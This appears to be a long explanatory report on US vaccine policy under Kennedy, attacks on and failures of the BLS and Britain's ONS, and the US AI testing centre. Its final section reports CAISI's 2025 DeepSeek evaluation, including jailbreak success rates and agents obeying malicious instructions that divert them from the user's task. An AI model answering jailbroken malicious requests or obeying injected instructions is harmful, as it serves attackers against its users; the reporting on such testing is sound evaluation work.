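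The committee reviews evidence in public, votes, and sends its recommendations to the CDC director. Once the director adopts them, they influence which vaccines insurers cover, as IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) explains. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines are free under Vaccines for Children, a federal programme that serves about half of American children.

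Kennedy said that the old committee was full of conflicts of interest and approved almost every vaccine, and that only a "clean sweep" could restore public confidence. The evidence that industry had captured the committee was thin. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of members declaring a financial conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Scientists can favour an industry that doesn't pay them, but this record does not justify dismissing all 17 members.

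Susan Monarez, Trump's nominee for CDC director, took office on 31 July 2025 and lost her job on 27 August. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded that she dismiss senior vaccine officials without cause and agree in advance to approve whatever the new panel recommended. Kennedy denied demanding the advance approval. They had spoken in private, so outsiders have to weigh one account against the other. Several senior CDC officials resigned in protest at her removal.

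If her account is accurate, Kennedy demanded that the CDC commit to the panel's conclusions before anyone had seen its evidence. In October 2020, by contrast, the FDA had committed to a standard of evidence and left the result open.

In November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had said that vaccines do not cause autism. The new text called this "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out the possibility. Kennedy told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself. The old heading stayed, with an asterisk and a note that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote had helped confirm Kennedy.

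Studies can show that any effect of a vaccine on autism risk must be small, but not that it is zero. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were 7% less likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not. The plausible range ran from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. The new page's claim that researchers had studied other infant vaccines less than MMR was fairer. But in 2025 another Danish study, of 1.2 million children, found no link between autism and the aluminium in many of those vaccines.

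In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. Its advisers did not vote on the change. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued over Kennedy's vaccine policies, and on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy blocked the cut. He also set aside votes by Kennedy's new vaccine panel, including one to weaken the recommendation that newborns get the hepatitis B vaccine, and barred 13 of the panel's members from serving. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy found Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people.

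The government appealed only the ban on the 13 members. Its lawyer argued in October that the ruling had left the committee unable to meet, because a court might block any new appointee too. The chief judge of the appeals court found it hard to tell what harm the ban was meant to prevent. The committee had not met since the March ruling, and *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) describes the result as a standstill. HHS is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026.

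On 10 August, Trump ordered the CDC to follow an assessment that favours fewer childhood vaccines. His executive order also calls for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots and presses states to relax their vaccine requirements, according to *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026). Merck stopped making the separate shots in 2009.

### The dispute over "gold standard science"

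Trump called the August order a victory for "gold standard science", as Associated Press' *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026) reports. The phrase comes from "Restoring Gold Standard Science", an earlier executive order he signed on 23 May 2025. The earlier order requires agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, free of conflicts of interest, and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind important decisions where the law allows.

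The administration argues that the agencies had already lost the public's trust and needed new people and more openness. The claim about trust is largely true. In early 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC for information about the coronavirus, according to KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy. By 2023, only 40% of Republicans trusted it on vaccines. The May order cites the CDC's advice on reopening schools during the pandemic as an example of the problem, because the agency had adopted suggestions from a teachers' union.

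Research also supports openness about drawbacks. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, published in 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that honest descriptions of a vaccine's disadvantages made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine. British ministers had relied on similar reassurance about beef in the 1990s. The administration has taken some real steps towards openness. In July 2025, for example, the FDA published more than 200 letters explaining why it had turned down drugs.

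Critics object mainly to having appointees enforce the order. It requires each agency head to put a senior appointee in charge of correcting scientific information that breaks the rules and disciplining those responsible. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that political appointees could use this power to suppress findings they dislike. The order also temporarily restored the scientific integrity policies of January 2021, when the health agencies had none of the procedures on political interference that GAO later recommended.

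The White House's 2003 plan for peer review also used the language of quality while moving control away from the agencies. Critics of the 2025 order teach most of its principles to their own students, so the best test is whether the administration follows them itself. On vaccines it often has not. It changed the autism page on the secretary's instructions and cut the vaccine schedule without a public vote, and both steps were less open than the procedures they replaced.

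### Trust by party

KFF has asked about trust in the CDC since the start of the pandemic. WYDaily (2025) reports the results by party for 2023 and 2025, and Particle.news' *CDC Trust Stays Low After Childhood Vaccine Schedule Cuts, KFF Finds* reports them for January 2026.

| Date | Subject of the question | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | coronavirus | 85% | – | 90% |
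| September 2023 | vaccines | 63% | 88% | 40% |
| Spring 2025 | vaccines | 59% | 70% | 51% |
| January 2026 | vaccines | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Summer 2026 | health in general | 51% | 58% | 49% |

The last row does not show that trust rose after January, because it comes from KFF's most recent wave, which asked about health information instead of vaccines. Sampling error would also make a small rise hard to detect. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* gives a margin of error of three percentage points for the January survey.

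Since 2023, Democrats' trust in the CDC has fallen by about 30 points, while Republicans' has risen by at most about nine. If people simply trusted an agency more when their own party ran it, Republicans would now trust the CDC about as much as Democrats did under President Biden, but their trust is nearly 40 points lower. In the latest survey wave, 64% of Republicans trusted Kennedy and 61% trusted Trump for health information. Many of them evidently trust the new leaders without trusting the agency those leaders control.

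The parties now agree more about the FDA, which 52% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trust, but trust this low is hardly a recovery. KFF (2026) also finds that fewer than half of the supporters of either party are confident that the health agencies base their decisions on science.

Trust fell further in another poll, *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. The share of adults who trust the CDC's recommendations dropped from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later. Republicans were the exception, as their share rose from 63% to 67%, according to PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026). In both polls, about half the country trusted the CDC in 2026, but the figures for Republicans differ. Some of the difference may come from the wording, which was "recommendations" in this poll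 and "information" in the other.

Neither poll can isolate the effect of one decision. When KFF asked directly about the January schedule change, just over half of those who had heard of it said it had lowered their trust in the agencies. Among Republicans, a quarter said their trust had fallen and a quarter said it had risen, so the change did little to win over the group whose trust the administration most wanted to regain.

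Vaccines have kept more support than the CDC has. In October 2026, KFF (2026) found that supporters of both parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines, although about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing them out is healthier.

### Rival recommenders

States and doctors began to replace the CDC's advice in 2025. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and several northeastern states formed a similar group. The American Academy of Pediatrics now publishes a childhood vaccine schedule that differs from the CDC's. By early 2026, more than 20 states, mostly led by Democrats, had said they would not follow the CDC's shorter schedule.

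Most of these bodies need someone to review the evidence for them, which the Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota began doing in 2025. The project publishes how it finds and reviews studies so that others can examine its conclusions, as former CDC director Rochelle Walensky told a conference covered by IDSA Reporter. European food regulators used a similar remedy when they published the studies behind pesticide approvals.

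The rivals start with some advantage in trust. In the Harvard poll, 66% of adults trusted their state public health agency's recommendations and 70% trusted their local agency's, down from 80% and 82% a year earlier, according to the de Beaumont Foundation. When KFF asked about "state government officials" instead, only 38% trusted them for health information, including 50% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans. In the same KFF survey, 86% of adults trusted their own doctor, including large majorities in both parties. A medical society that persuades doctors can therefore reach Republican families who would ignore a statement from California's governor.

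But the rivals cannot do everything the federal committee did. Only its votes can add a vaccine to Vaccines for Children. Private insurers, through their trade association, promised in September 2025 to keep covering the vaccines then recommended, but only until the end of 2026. Walensky listed questions that remain unsettled nationally, such as whether babies in a measles outbreak should get an extra early dose. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said they don't have the resources to take over permanently.

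A second authority can make advice more convincing if the two agree. Suppose a parent has no view on a yes-or-no question and thinks each authority has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the other. If both give the same answer, the parent can be about 94% sure of it, since 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. If they give opposite answers, each is equally likely to be right, so the parent has learned nothing. In practice, people may avoid this problem by listening only to the authority their party prefers. They then feel as sure as before but never hear the other side's evidence.

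Disagreement about measles affects even people who take no part in it, because an outbreak can spread once immunity falls much below 95%. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) reports that the new federal policy coincided with falling vaccination rates, more exemptions from school requirements and a major return of measles. The policy cannot have started the decline in vaccination, because the share of children starting school with the MMR vaccine had already fallen from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, before the CDC changed its schedule.

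At the same conference, Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the CDC's vaccine centre until he resigned over Monarez's dismissal, advised doctors to check other sources before deciding whether to believe updates to the agency's website. Doctors have the training to do this, but most of their patients will have to rely on someone else's judgment.

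## Statistics offices in the United States and Britain, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and accused the bureau of rigging its job figures. Nobody has produced evidence that BLS falsified anything, before the dismissal or since, whereas the official figures in Argentina and Greece were false. The law protected Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) well from ministers, but so few people answered its main jobs survey that the office suspended the results in October 2023.

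### How BLS counts jobs

The United States has almost 160 million payroll jobs, far too many to count every month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of employers how many people are on their payrolls, and uses a model to account for firms that have just opened or closed. It publishes a first estimate early the next month and revises it in each of the following two months, mainly because some employers reply late.

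Late replies can change the result a great deal. Suppose 70% of the sample replies on time and reports that employment grew by 0.1%, or about 160,000 jobs nationally. If the other 30% then report a fall of 0.2%, average growth drops to 0.01%, or 16,000 jobs. The first estimate was too high by 144,000, though nobody manipulated it.

The bureau also adjusts its job figures for the season. In July 2025 the unadjusted number of jobs fell by more than a million, as it does every summer when schools close. The bureau reported a gain of 73,000 because the fall was slightly smaller than usual for July. As new data arrive, the bureau recalculates the usual seasonal changes, which alters the figures for earlier months.

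The revisions that led to the dismissal came out on 1 August 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025). BLS cut its estimate of job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June, a total reduction of 258,000. *Revisions to BLS employment data* (2025), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, attributes 182,000 of this to late replies, which lowered the unadjusted figures, and the other 76,000 to new seasonal factors. The two effects sometimes cancel out, but this time both lowered the total.

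BLS estimates the total number of jobs, and its revision lowered the June total by only 0.16%, from 159.724 million to 159.466 million. June's job growth still shrank by about 90%, because monthly growth is the small difference between two huge numbers, and a tiny error in either can be larger than the growth itself. BLS regards a monthly change of less than about 136,000 as statistically insignificant, so even the original June figure was only just large enough to be significant.

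Each year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) resets its survey-based estimate of March employment to match unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers file. For March 2025, this benchmark revision removed 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%. Over the previous ten years, the revision had averaged 0.2% of all jobs and never exceeded 0.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). A news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd attributed the unusually large revisions since the pandemic to low response rates and trouble with the model. The preliminary revision for March 2026 is much smaller, a cut of 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026).

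Few people see the monthly jobs figure before its release at 8:30 on a Friday morning. The American Statistical Association says the commissioner sees it only shortly beforehand. White House economic officials get a copy on Thursday afternoon, sign a confidentiality agreement and write a summary for the president, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures*.

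### Nixon and the release rules

Many of the rules about publication date from a dispute in 1971. For about 20 years, the bureau's statisticians had explained the unemployment figures to reporters at a monthly briefing. When the rate for January 1971 fell by 0.2 percentage points to 6.0%, Labor Secretary James Hodgson called the drop "very significant". Harold Goldstein, the assistant commissioner who gave the briefing, called it "marginally significant". A month later he described another drop of the same size as "sort of mixed", and the administration cancelled the briefings, according to the History News Network.

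President Richard Nixon also wanted changes at the bureau itself. His aides planned to wait until that April to start work on them. One aide explained in a White House memo that waiting would reduce "the potential for political interference charges" from the press.

In July the bureau attributed a sharp fall in unemployment to a statistical quirk. Nixon demanded to know why it had not said the same when unemployment rose, according to a transcript by Hughes, Matthews and Selverstone in *Richard Nixon, Charles W. “Chuck” Colson, James D. Hodgson*. The bureau had in fact done so in 1970, when it attributed a large rise mostly to "a quirk in timing". Newspapers had used the word "quirk" for both the rise and the fall.

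Nixon then ordered his personnel chief, Frederic Malek, to investigate what White House memos called a "Jewish cabal" at the bureau. On 27 July Malek reported that 13 of its 35 top officials were Jewish. The Washington Post's *GOP Official Drew Up List on Jews* (1988) made this public after reporters found his memo in the archives. Less than two months after Malek's report, the administration moved two senior officials, including Goldstein, to less visible jobs.

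The public part of the quarrel led to two protections that still exist. Congress began holding monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the Office of Management and Budget issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which tells agencies how to release important economic figures. The office revised the directive in its *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). It now covers 36 statistics, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. The responsible agency must publish each one on a date fixed in advance, so a government cannot delay a bad number until after an election. Officials outside the agency may not comment on it until at least 30 minutes after its release.

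These rules protect the figures but not the commissioner in charge of them. The commissioner's term is by law four years "unless sooner removed", and the president can end it early.

### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025 a reporter emailed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for her response to Trump's statement that he was going to fire her. She assumed it was only a threat until she found a termination letter among her other emails, she said in a 2026 interview excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist.

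Trump claimed that the day's job figures had been "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". Two days later his economic adviser Kevin Hassett gave a milder reason for firing the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, saying the administration wanted "more transparent and more reliable" data. Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* reports both explanations, but only the second has much to support it.

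McEntarfer was badly placed to rig the figures, because she had no part in calculating them. Rigging also doesn't fit the timing, since anyone at BLS who wanted to embarrass the president could have published weak figures for May and June in the first place, instead of giving him two good months and correcting them later. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had already warned on 17 July that large downward revisions were likely, and other official data based on state records supported his warning. The August report even contained some news that suited Trump, such as a bigger fall in federal employment than BLS had reported before.

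In February 2026, six months after McEntarfer left, BLS further lowered its estimate of job growth in 2025, from 584,000 to 181,000, Reuters reported. The bureau's earlier figures had overstated job growth, which is evidence against the idea that it was trying to make Trump's record look bad.

Trump had also accused the bureau of rigging its figures in 2024, when a downward revision showed fewer jobs under President Biden than BLS had first reported. He claimed the earlier estimates were a fraud to help Biden. BLS again published estimates that turned out too high in 2025, which by the same reasoning would have been a fraud to help Trump.

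Hassett had a better argument, because the revisions were large. Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) reports that the cuts for May and June were the steepest since the pandemic and cites low response rates as one cause. Leaders of the American Economic Association replied that revisions show a commitment to accuracy. Correcting errors does make a bureau more trustworthy, and large revisions are common when the economy is turning. But users also need the first estimate to be reasonably close, and the benchmark revision for March 2025 was outside the range of the previous decade. The large revisions were a quality problem, and dismissing the commissioner did nothing to get more employers to answer the survey.

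The American Statistical Association could find no press coverage of McEntarfer's confirmation in January 2024, when 86 senators, including the future vice president JD Vance, voted for her. But it called the coverage of her firing unprecedented in the history of federal statistics.

### The bureau after McEntarfer

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, ran BLS for a year, until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47. The vote also covered dozens of other nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Matsumoto.

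Matsumoto is an inflation expert who joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House when Trump picked him as commissioner. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, welcomed the choice because he comes from inside the bureau and has no history of political publications (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). He promised senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance, with the supporting research. If he keeps this promise, nobody will be able to choose a method after seeing its results.

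BLS figures have not become noticeably more favorable to the president since McEntarfer's dismissal. The bureau has reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation related to the war with Iran. A few hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. These unfavorable reports are the best available evidence that nobody is manipulating the numbers.

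The release rules held up less well. On the evening of Thursday 8 January 2026, Trump posted a chart containing job figures that BLS was due to publish the next morning, about 12 hours later according to Bloomberg's *Trump Posted Unpublished Jobs Data Early on Social Media* (2026). The chart showed that 654,000 private jobs had been added since January 2025. Anyone could subtract the published total through November to get December's gain plus any revisions, and trade on it overnight. Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them." The White House said it would review its procedures, according to Fortune (2026). Groshen noted that early disclosure can in theory lead to fines or prison, but that earlier offenders had usually got off lightly.

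Losing money and staff has damaged the statistics more visibly than the accusation of rigging has. Administrations of both parties had underfunded BLS for years, and in 2025 it lost many experienced people in the mass federal layoffs and resignations. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Most of the jobs it has advertised since then are entry-level. BLS now collects fewer prices for the consumer price index and has stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. The administration also disbanded the outside committees that advised the bureau on its methods.

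McEntarfer recalled a meeting with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut federal spending. She had brought a list of AI projects that needed resources. She said DOGE's representative wanted to fire the statisticians and replace them with AI, but could not explain how that would work.

A 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 left permanent gaps in American statistics. The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first missing month in the history of the series, because no one was interviewing households. Monthly inflation rates for October and November are missing too. Users lost data, as they had when Brazil's government chose to withhold its Covid figures, but the cause this time was a budget dispute unrelated to statistics.

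Groshen's main remaining worry is a new employment category that would remove job protection from about 50,000 federal workers in posts that influence policy. She fears that the administration will apply it to statisticians, who produce numbers that affect policy but do not make policy themselves. A president who could dismiss the people who calculate the figures would have far more power over the figures than one who can dismiss only the commissioner.

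### Did Americans stop trusting the figures?

The share of Americans who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 53% in June 2025, two months before the dismissal, to 47% in March 2026, according to the polling firm SSRS. With about 1,030 people in each poll, the drop is slightly larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

| Share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence | June 2025 | March 2026 |
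|---|---|---|
| In federal statistics: all adults | 27% | 20% |
| In federal statistics: Democrats | 33% | 21% |
| In federal statistics: independents | 25% | 18% |
| In the federal government: all adults | 14% | 10% |
| In their state government: all adults | 21% | 16% |

Each of the three institutions in the table lost about a quarter of the people who had been confident in it. State governments were among them, though they had nothing to do with McEntarfer's dismissal. Much of the decline may therefore come from a general loss of confidence in government rather than from Trump's attack. The shutdown also happened between the two polls and may have contributed.

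Republicans and Democrats trust federal statistics at similar rates, whereas trust in vaccine advice has divided by party. In March 2026, 53% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats tended to trust the statistics, a difference too small to be significant. Among independents, 39% did. People in the two parties may have different reasons for distrust. Some Republicans may believe the bureau was rigged before the dismissal, while some Democrats may fear that it will be rigged now. Confidence fell most among Democrats, which is consistent with the dismissal worrying people more than the accusation convinced them, but the poll did not ask for reasons.

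Opinions of the bureau's work changed less. SSRS found no significant change in the share of respondents who consider the statistics accurate (42% in 2026) or the share who consider the people producing them honest and professional (35%). An American Statistical Association survey found a clear drop in perceived accuracy between June and September 2025. That drop may have been a short-lived reaction to the news, or the results may differ because the two surveys use different panels.

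The effect of McEntarfer's dismissal on markets is harder to judge. Government bond yields fell sharply on 1 August 2025, but the fall began with the weak job figures that morning, hours before Trump dismissed her. Traders evidently believed the figures, which Trump later called rigged. JPMorgan's chief US economist, Michael Feroli, warned afterwards that the dismissal posed risks to monetary policy and financial stability, but this was a forecast rather than a measured effect.

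Distrust of the BLS price index should raise the interest that investors demand on inflation-linked Treasury bonds, a $2.1 trillion market. If investors saw a 10% chance that the government would understate inflation by one percentage point a year, they should demand about 0.1 percentage points of extra interest, which would cost the Treasury about $2.1 billion a year across the whole market. But bond yields often move by that much in a week for other reasons, so researchers would find the effect very hard to detect.

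### Britain's independent authority

Britain gave its statisticians much stronger legal protection. Until 2008 the ONS answered to Treasury ministers. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 put it under a new body, the UK Statistics Authority, which answers directly to Parliament. The authority includes a regulator, now called the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks official statistics against a code of practice and can take away their accreditation. BLS has no equivalent regulator. The act also gave a legal basis to the existing post of National Statistician, whose holder advises the government on statistics and also ran the ONS until 2025.

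The British have been answering surveys about official statistics since 2004. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had a trust rating of 87% in 2023, close to its 88% in 2018 and 89% in 2021. Among those who never used its statistics, 82% trusted it. An earlier survey, reported in Research Live's *British public trust ONS statistics, ‘but not how they are used’*, found that 81% trusted the ONS's figures, but only 28% thought the government presented them honestly. The equivalent figure for trust in ONS statistics was 85% in 2023.

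These results do not show that the 2007 act caused the trust, since few people know much about the arrangements it set up. In 2023, only 22% said they knew the authority at least somewhat, and 18% said the same of the regulator. But 94% thought it important to have a body that keeps political interference out of official statistics.

The survey interviews ran from 4 October to 17 December 2023. During those weeks the ONS suspended its main employment figures, and the regulator withdrew their accreditation. Even so, 80% of respondents with an opinion agreed that official employment statistics reflect real changes in the country. Robert Chote, the authority's chair at the time, said he would not be surprised if the next survey looked different.

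### How the Labour Force Survey failed

The ONS measures employment and unemployment by interviewing households in its Labour Force Survey. During the pandemic it enlarged the sample to make up for falling response rates. It then dropped the extra households, and the results almost immediately became too unreliable to publish. Between July and September 2023, only 12.7% of the households it approached took part.

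A small sample makes the results vary more from month to month. A worse problem arises if the people who answer differ from those who don't. If 75% of working-age people have a job, and 20% of them answer the survey compared with 21% of people without one, then a survey sent to 1,000 people gets answers from 150 workers and about 52 others, and puts the employment rate at 74%. The one-point difference in response rates lowers the result by almost a point. A larger sample would not help, because it would contain the same imbalance.

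Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, spoke to more than 200 ONS staff to find out what had gone wrong. In *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* (2025), he traces the failure to a series of budget decisions. The ONS had underspent its budget in 2021–22. To avoid doing so again, it let some departments spend faster than their allocations allowed. These departments spent too much, and the ONS had to make cuts mid-year. It spread the cuts across the whole organization, including the household surveys, which had not overspent. That left too few interviewers, and the ONS had to drop the enlarged sample.

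Devereux thought the leadership had been too interested in new projects. One of these, a £178 million service for linking government data, attracted few users outside the ONS. Meanwhile, the teams that produced basic economic statistics worked with old software and too few people. When staff warned that quality was slipping, some leaders dismissed them as lacking accountability. Devereux considered the resulting errors "almost inevitable" and noted that many experienced senior people had left.

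In Devereux's account, no minister asked for a wrong number, and the errors did not consistently favour anyone. The government set the ONS's budget, but he mostly blames how the organization spent it. His evidence came mainly from staff, who had reason to blame their superiors. Still, the budgets reflect the decisions he describes, and the authority and the Cabinet Office accepted all three of his recommendations.

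### Repairing the survey

The ONS has won back many of the missing respondents. The response rate reached 21.3% in early 2025 and was close to its pre-pandemic level by the end of that year, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the UK Statistical System 2026* (2026). But the recovery is fragile. In May and June 2026 the ONS mistakenly assigned too few telephone interviewers to the survey and lost about 1,200 household interviews, or 19%, in the part of the sample that had been interviewed before.

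To find out how far off the old figures were, the ONS linked its survey to tax records that show who is on a payroll. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes the method. Each person in the survey is weighted to represent many people in the population, roughly 2,000 when the sample was smallest. The researchers adjusted these weights until the survey's estimate of the number of employees matched the tax records, after allowing for differences in who counts as an employee.

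With the new weights, the employment rate in early 2024 was 0.8 percentage points higher than the published figure, a difference of roughly a third of a million people. The published rate had been too high at the height of the pandemic and was about right in 2025. Britain's recovery was therefore stronger than official figures suggested at the time. The ONS calls this early research and has not changed its official series. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, had already used outside data to estimate a larger error, so the public did not have to rely on the ONS alone to discover the problem.

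Tax records are much less useful for measuring unemployment. They show who has a job, but not whether someone without one is looking for work or caring for a child. McEntarfer made the same point about the United States. She would like to use more government records for wages and keep the surveys for questions that only the people surveyed can answer.

Repairing a survey can also distort the trends it reports. If the survey missed too many workers in 2024 and reaches them in 2025, employment appears to grow even if nobody has found a job. In October 2026 the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer. The ONS said survey improvements had probably inflated the growth temporarily, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). The ONS has advised people to use the payroll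 data to judge changes in employment.

The next month's figures were just as confusing. Unemployment fell to 4.6%, but more people claimed unemployment-related benefits and the payroll count fell by 32,000. The Labour MP Chris Curtis complained about this in *We don’t know how many people are unemployed* (2026), arguing that ministers get blame in some months and credit in others for changes that may never have happened. His doubts are more persuasive because his party was in government and the fall in unemployment was good news for it.

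### Attack, underfunding and error

Trump's accusation reached far more people than any technical failure, but its measurable effect on trust was modest and hard to separate from other causes. It may do more harm later. Argentines who knew that official inflation was about ten points too low could add ten points, but an American who believes that BLS rigs its figures, sometimes for one party and sometimes for the other, does not know whether to add or subtract and can only ignore them. The commissioner's dismissal also gave people who had trusted BLS a reason to doubt any good news it published afterward.

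Underfunding gets less attention, but it makes accusations of fraud easier to believe. When fewer employers reply on time, early estimates become less accurate and revisions grow, and a hostile politician can present the revisions as proof. If some employers then decide the survey isn't worth answering, the next revisions will be even larger. Nobody has shown that employers in the United States have stopped answering for this reason, but McEntarfer names falling response rates and tight budgets as the main threats to the system.

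Ordinary errors in Britain's employment figures had surprisingly little effect on public opinion, at least in the first weeks. Economists noticed them at once because they could compare the survey with payroll records, but most other people had no reason to follow the dispute. Public trust was therefore a poor guide to the figures' quality, and the regulator's decision to withdraw accreditation was a much better guide. The regulator suspended or cancelled 4 accreditations in 2023/24, 16 in 2024/25 and 23 in 2025/26. Fourteen of the 16 in 2024/25 followed from problems with the Labour Force Survey or a larger survey built on it. The regulator calls the increase in some ways a sign of health. That is a convenient way to describe bad news, but users are better off with a warning than with an accredited number that is wrong.

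Legal protection worked in both countries against the threats it was designed for. In the United States, release rules and career staff prevented manipulation of the figures after the president had shown his anger, but the rules could not protect McEntarfer's job or the BLS's budget. British law kept ministers far enough from the statistics that few people had reason to suspect them when the jobs survey broke down, but it could not make the ONS look after its most important survey. Independence may have slowed the response in Britain. The authority's board depended on the ONS for information about the office's performance, and Devereux thought that stronger intervention might have changed the office's direction sooner.

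The usual American proposal is to give each statistical agency a separate budget, which would protect BLS from a hostile department. It would not have prevented the British failure, because the ONS made the damaging cuts itself. Devereux recommended splitting the top job between an experienced manager, who would run the ONS, and a National Statistician, who would concentrate on statistics. Darren Tierney took the management job in 2025. The post of National Statistician became vacant that December, and the government had still not filled it in late June 2026, so the regulator had to address most of its recommendations to a future appointee.

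## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US government's AI testing centre measures what AI models can do and how easily people can misuse them. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. A law sets the term of the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a directive requires the bureau to publish its job figures on dates fixed in advance. The testing centre has no such protection because Congress has never written its duties into law. Outsiders can repeat some of its tests on models that anyone can download, but not its tests of unreleased models.

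### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute was part of NIST, which was still repairing its reputation among cryptographers. NIST has no power over AI companies, so the institute had to ask them for access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements in 2024 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

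On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less concerned in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, because the centre would still test models and look for security flaws. The name change alone proves little, since Britain's AI Safety Institute also dropped "safety" and is now the AI Security Institute.

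The centre's new duties were a bigger change. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas in a March presentation, including tracking competition with China and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". An evaluator with that job has a reason to find that American models are better. Britain's agriculture ministry was in a similar position when it both promoted farming and told the public that beef was safe.

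### The 2025 report on DeepSeek

CAISI published its first big evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

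- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
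- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

In a statement for the announcement, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The 30-minute rule for job figures does not cover AI tests, and his interpretation appeared in the second paragraph, before most of the results.

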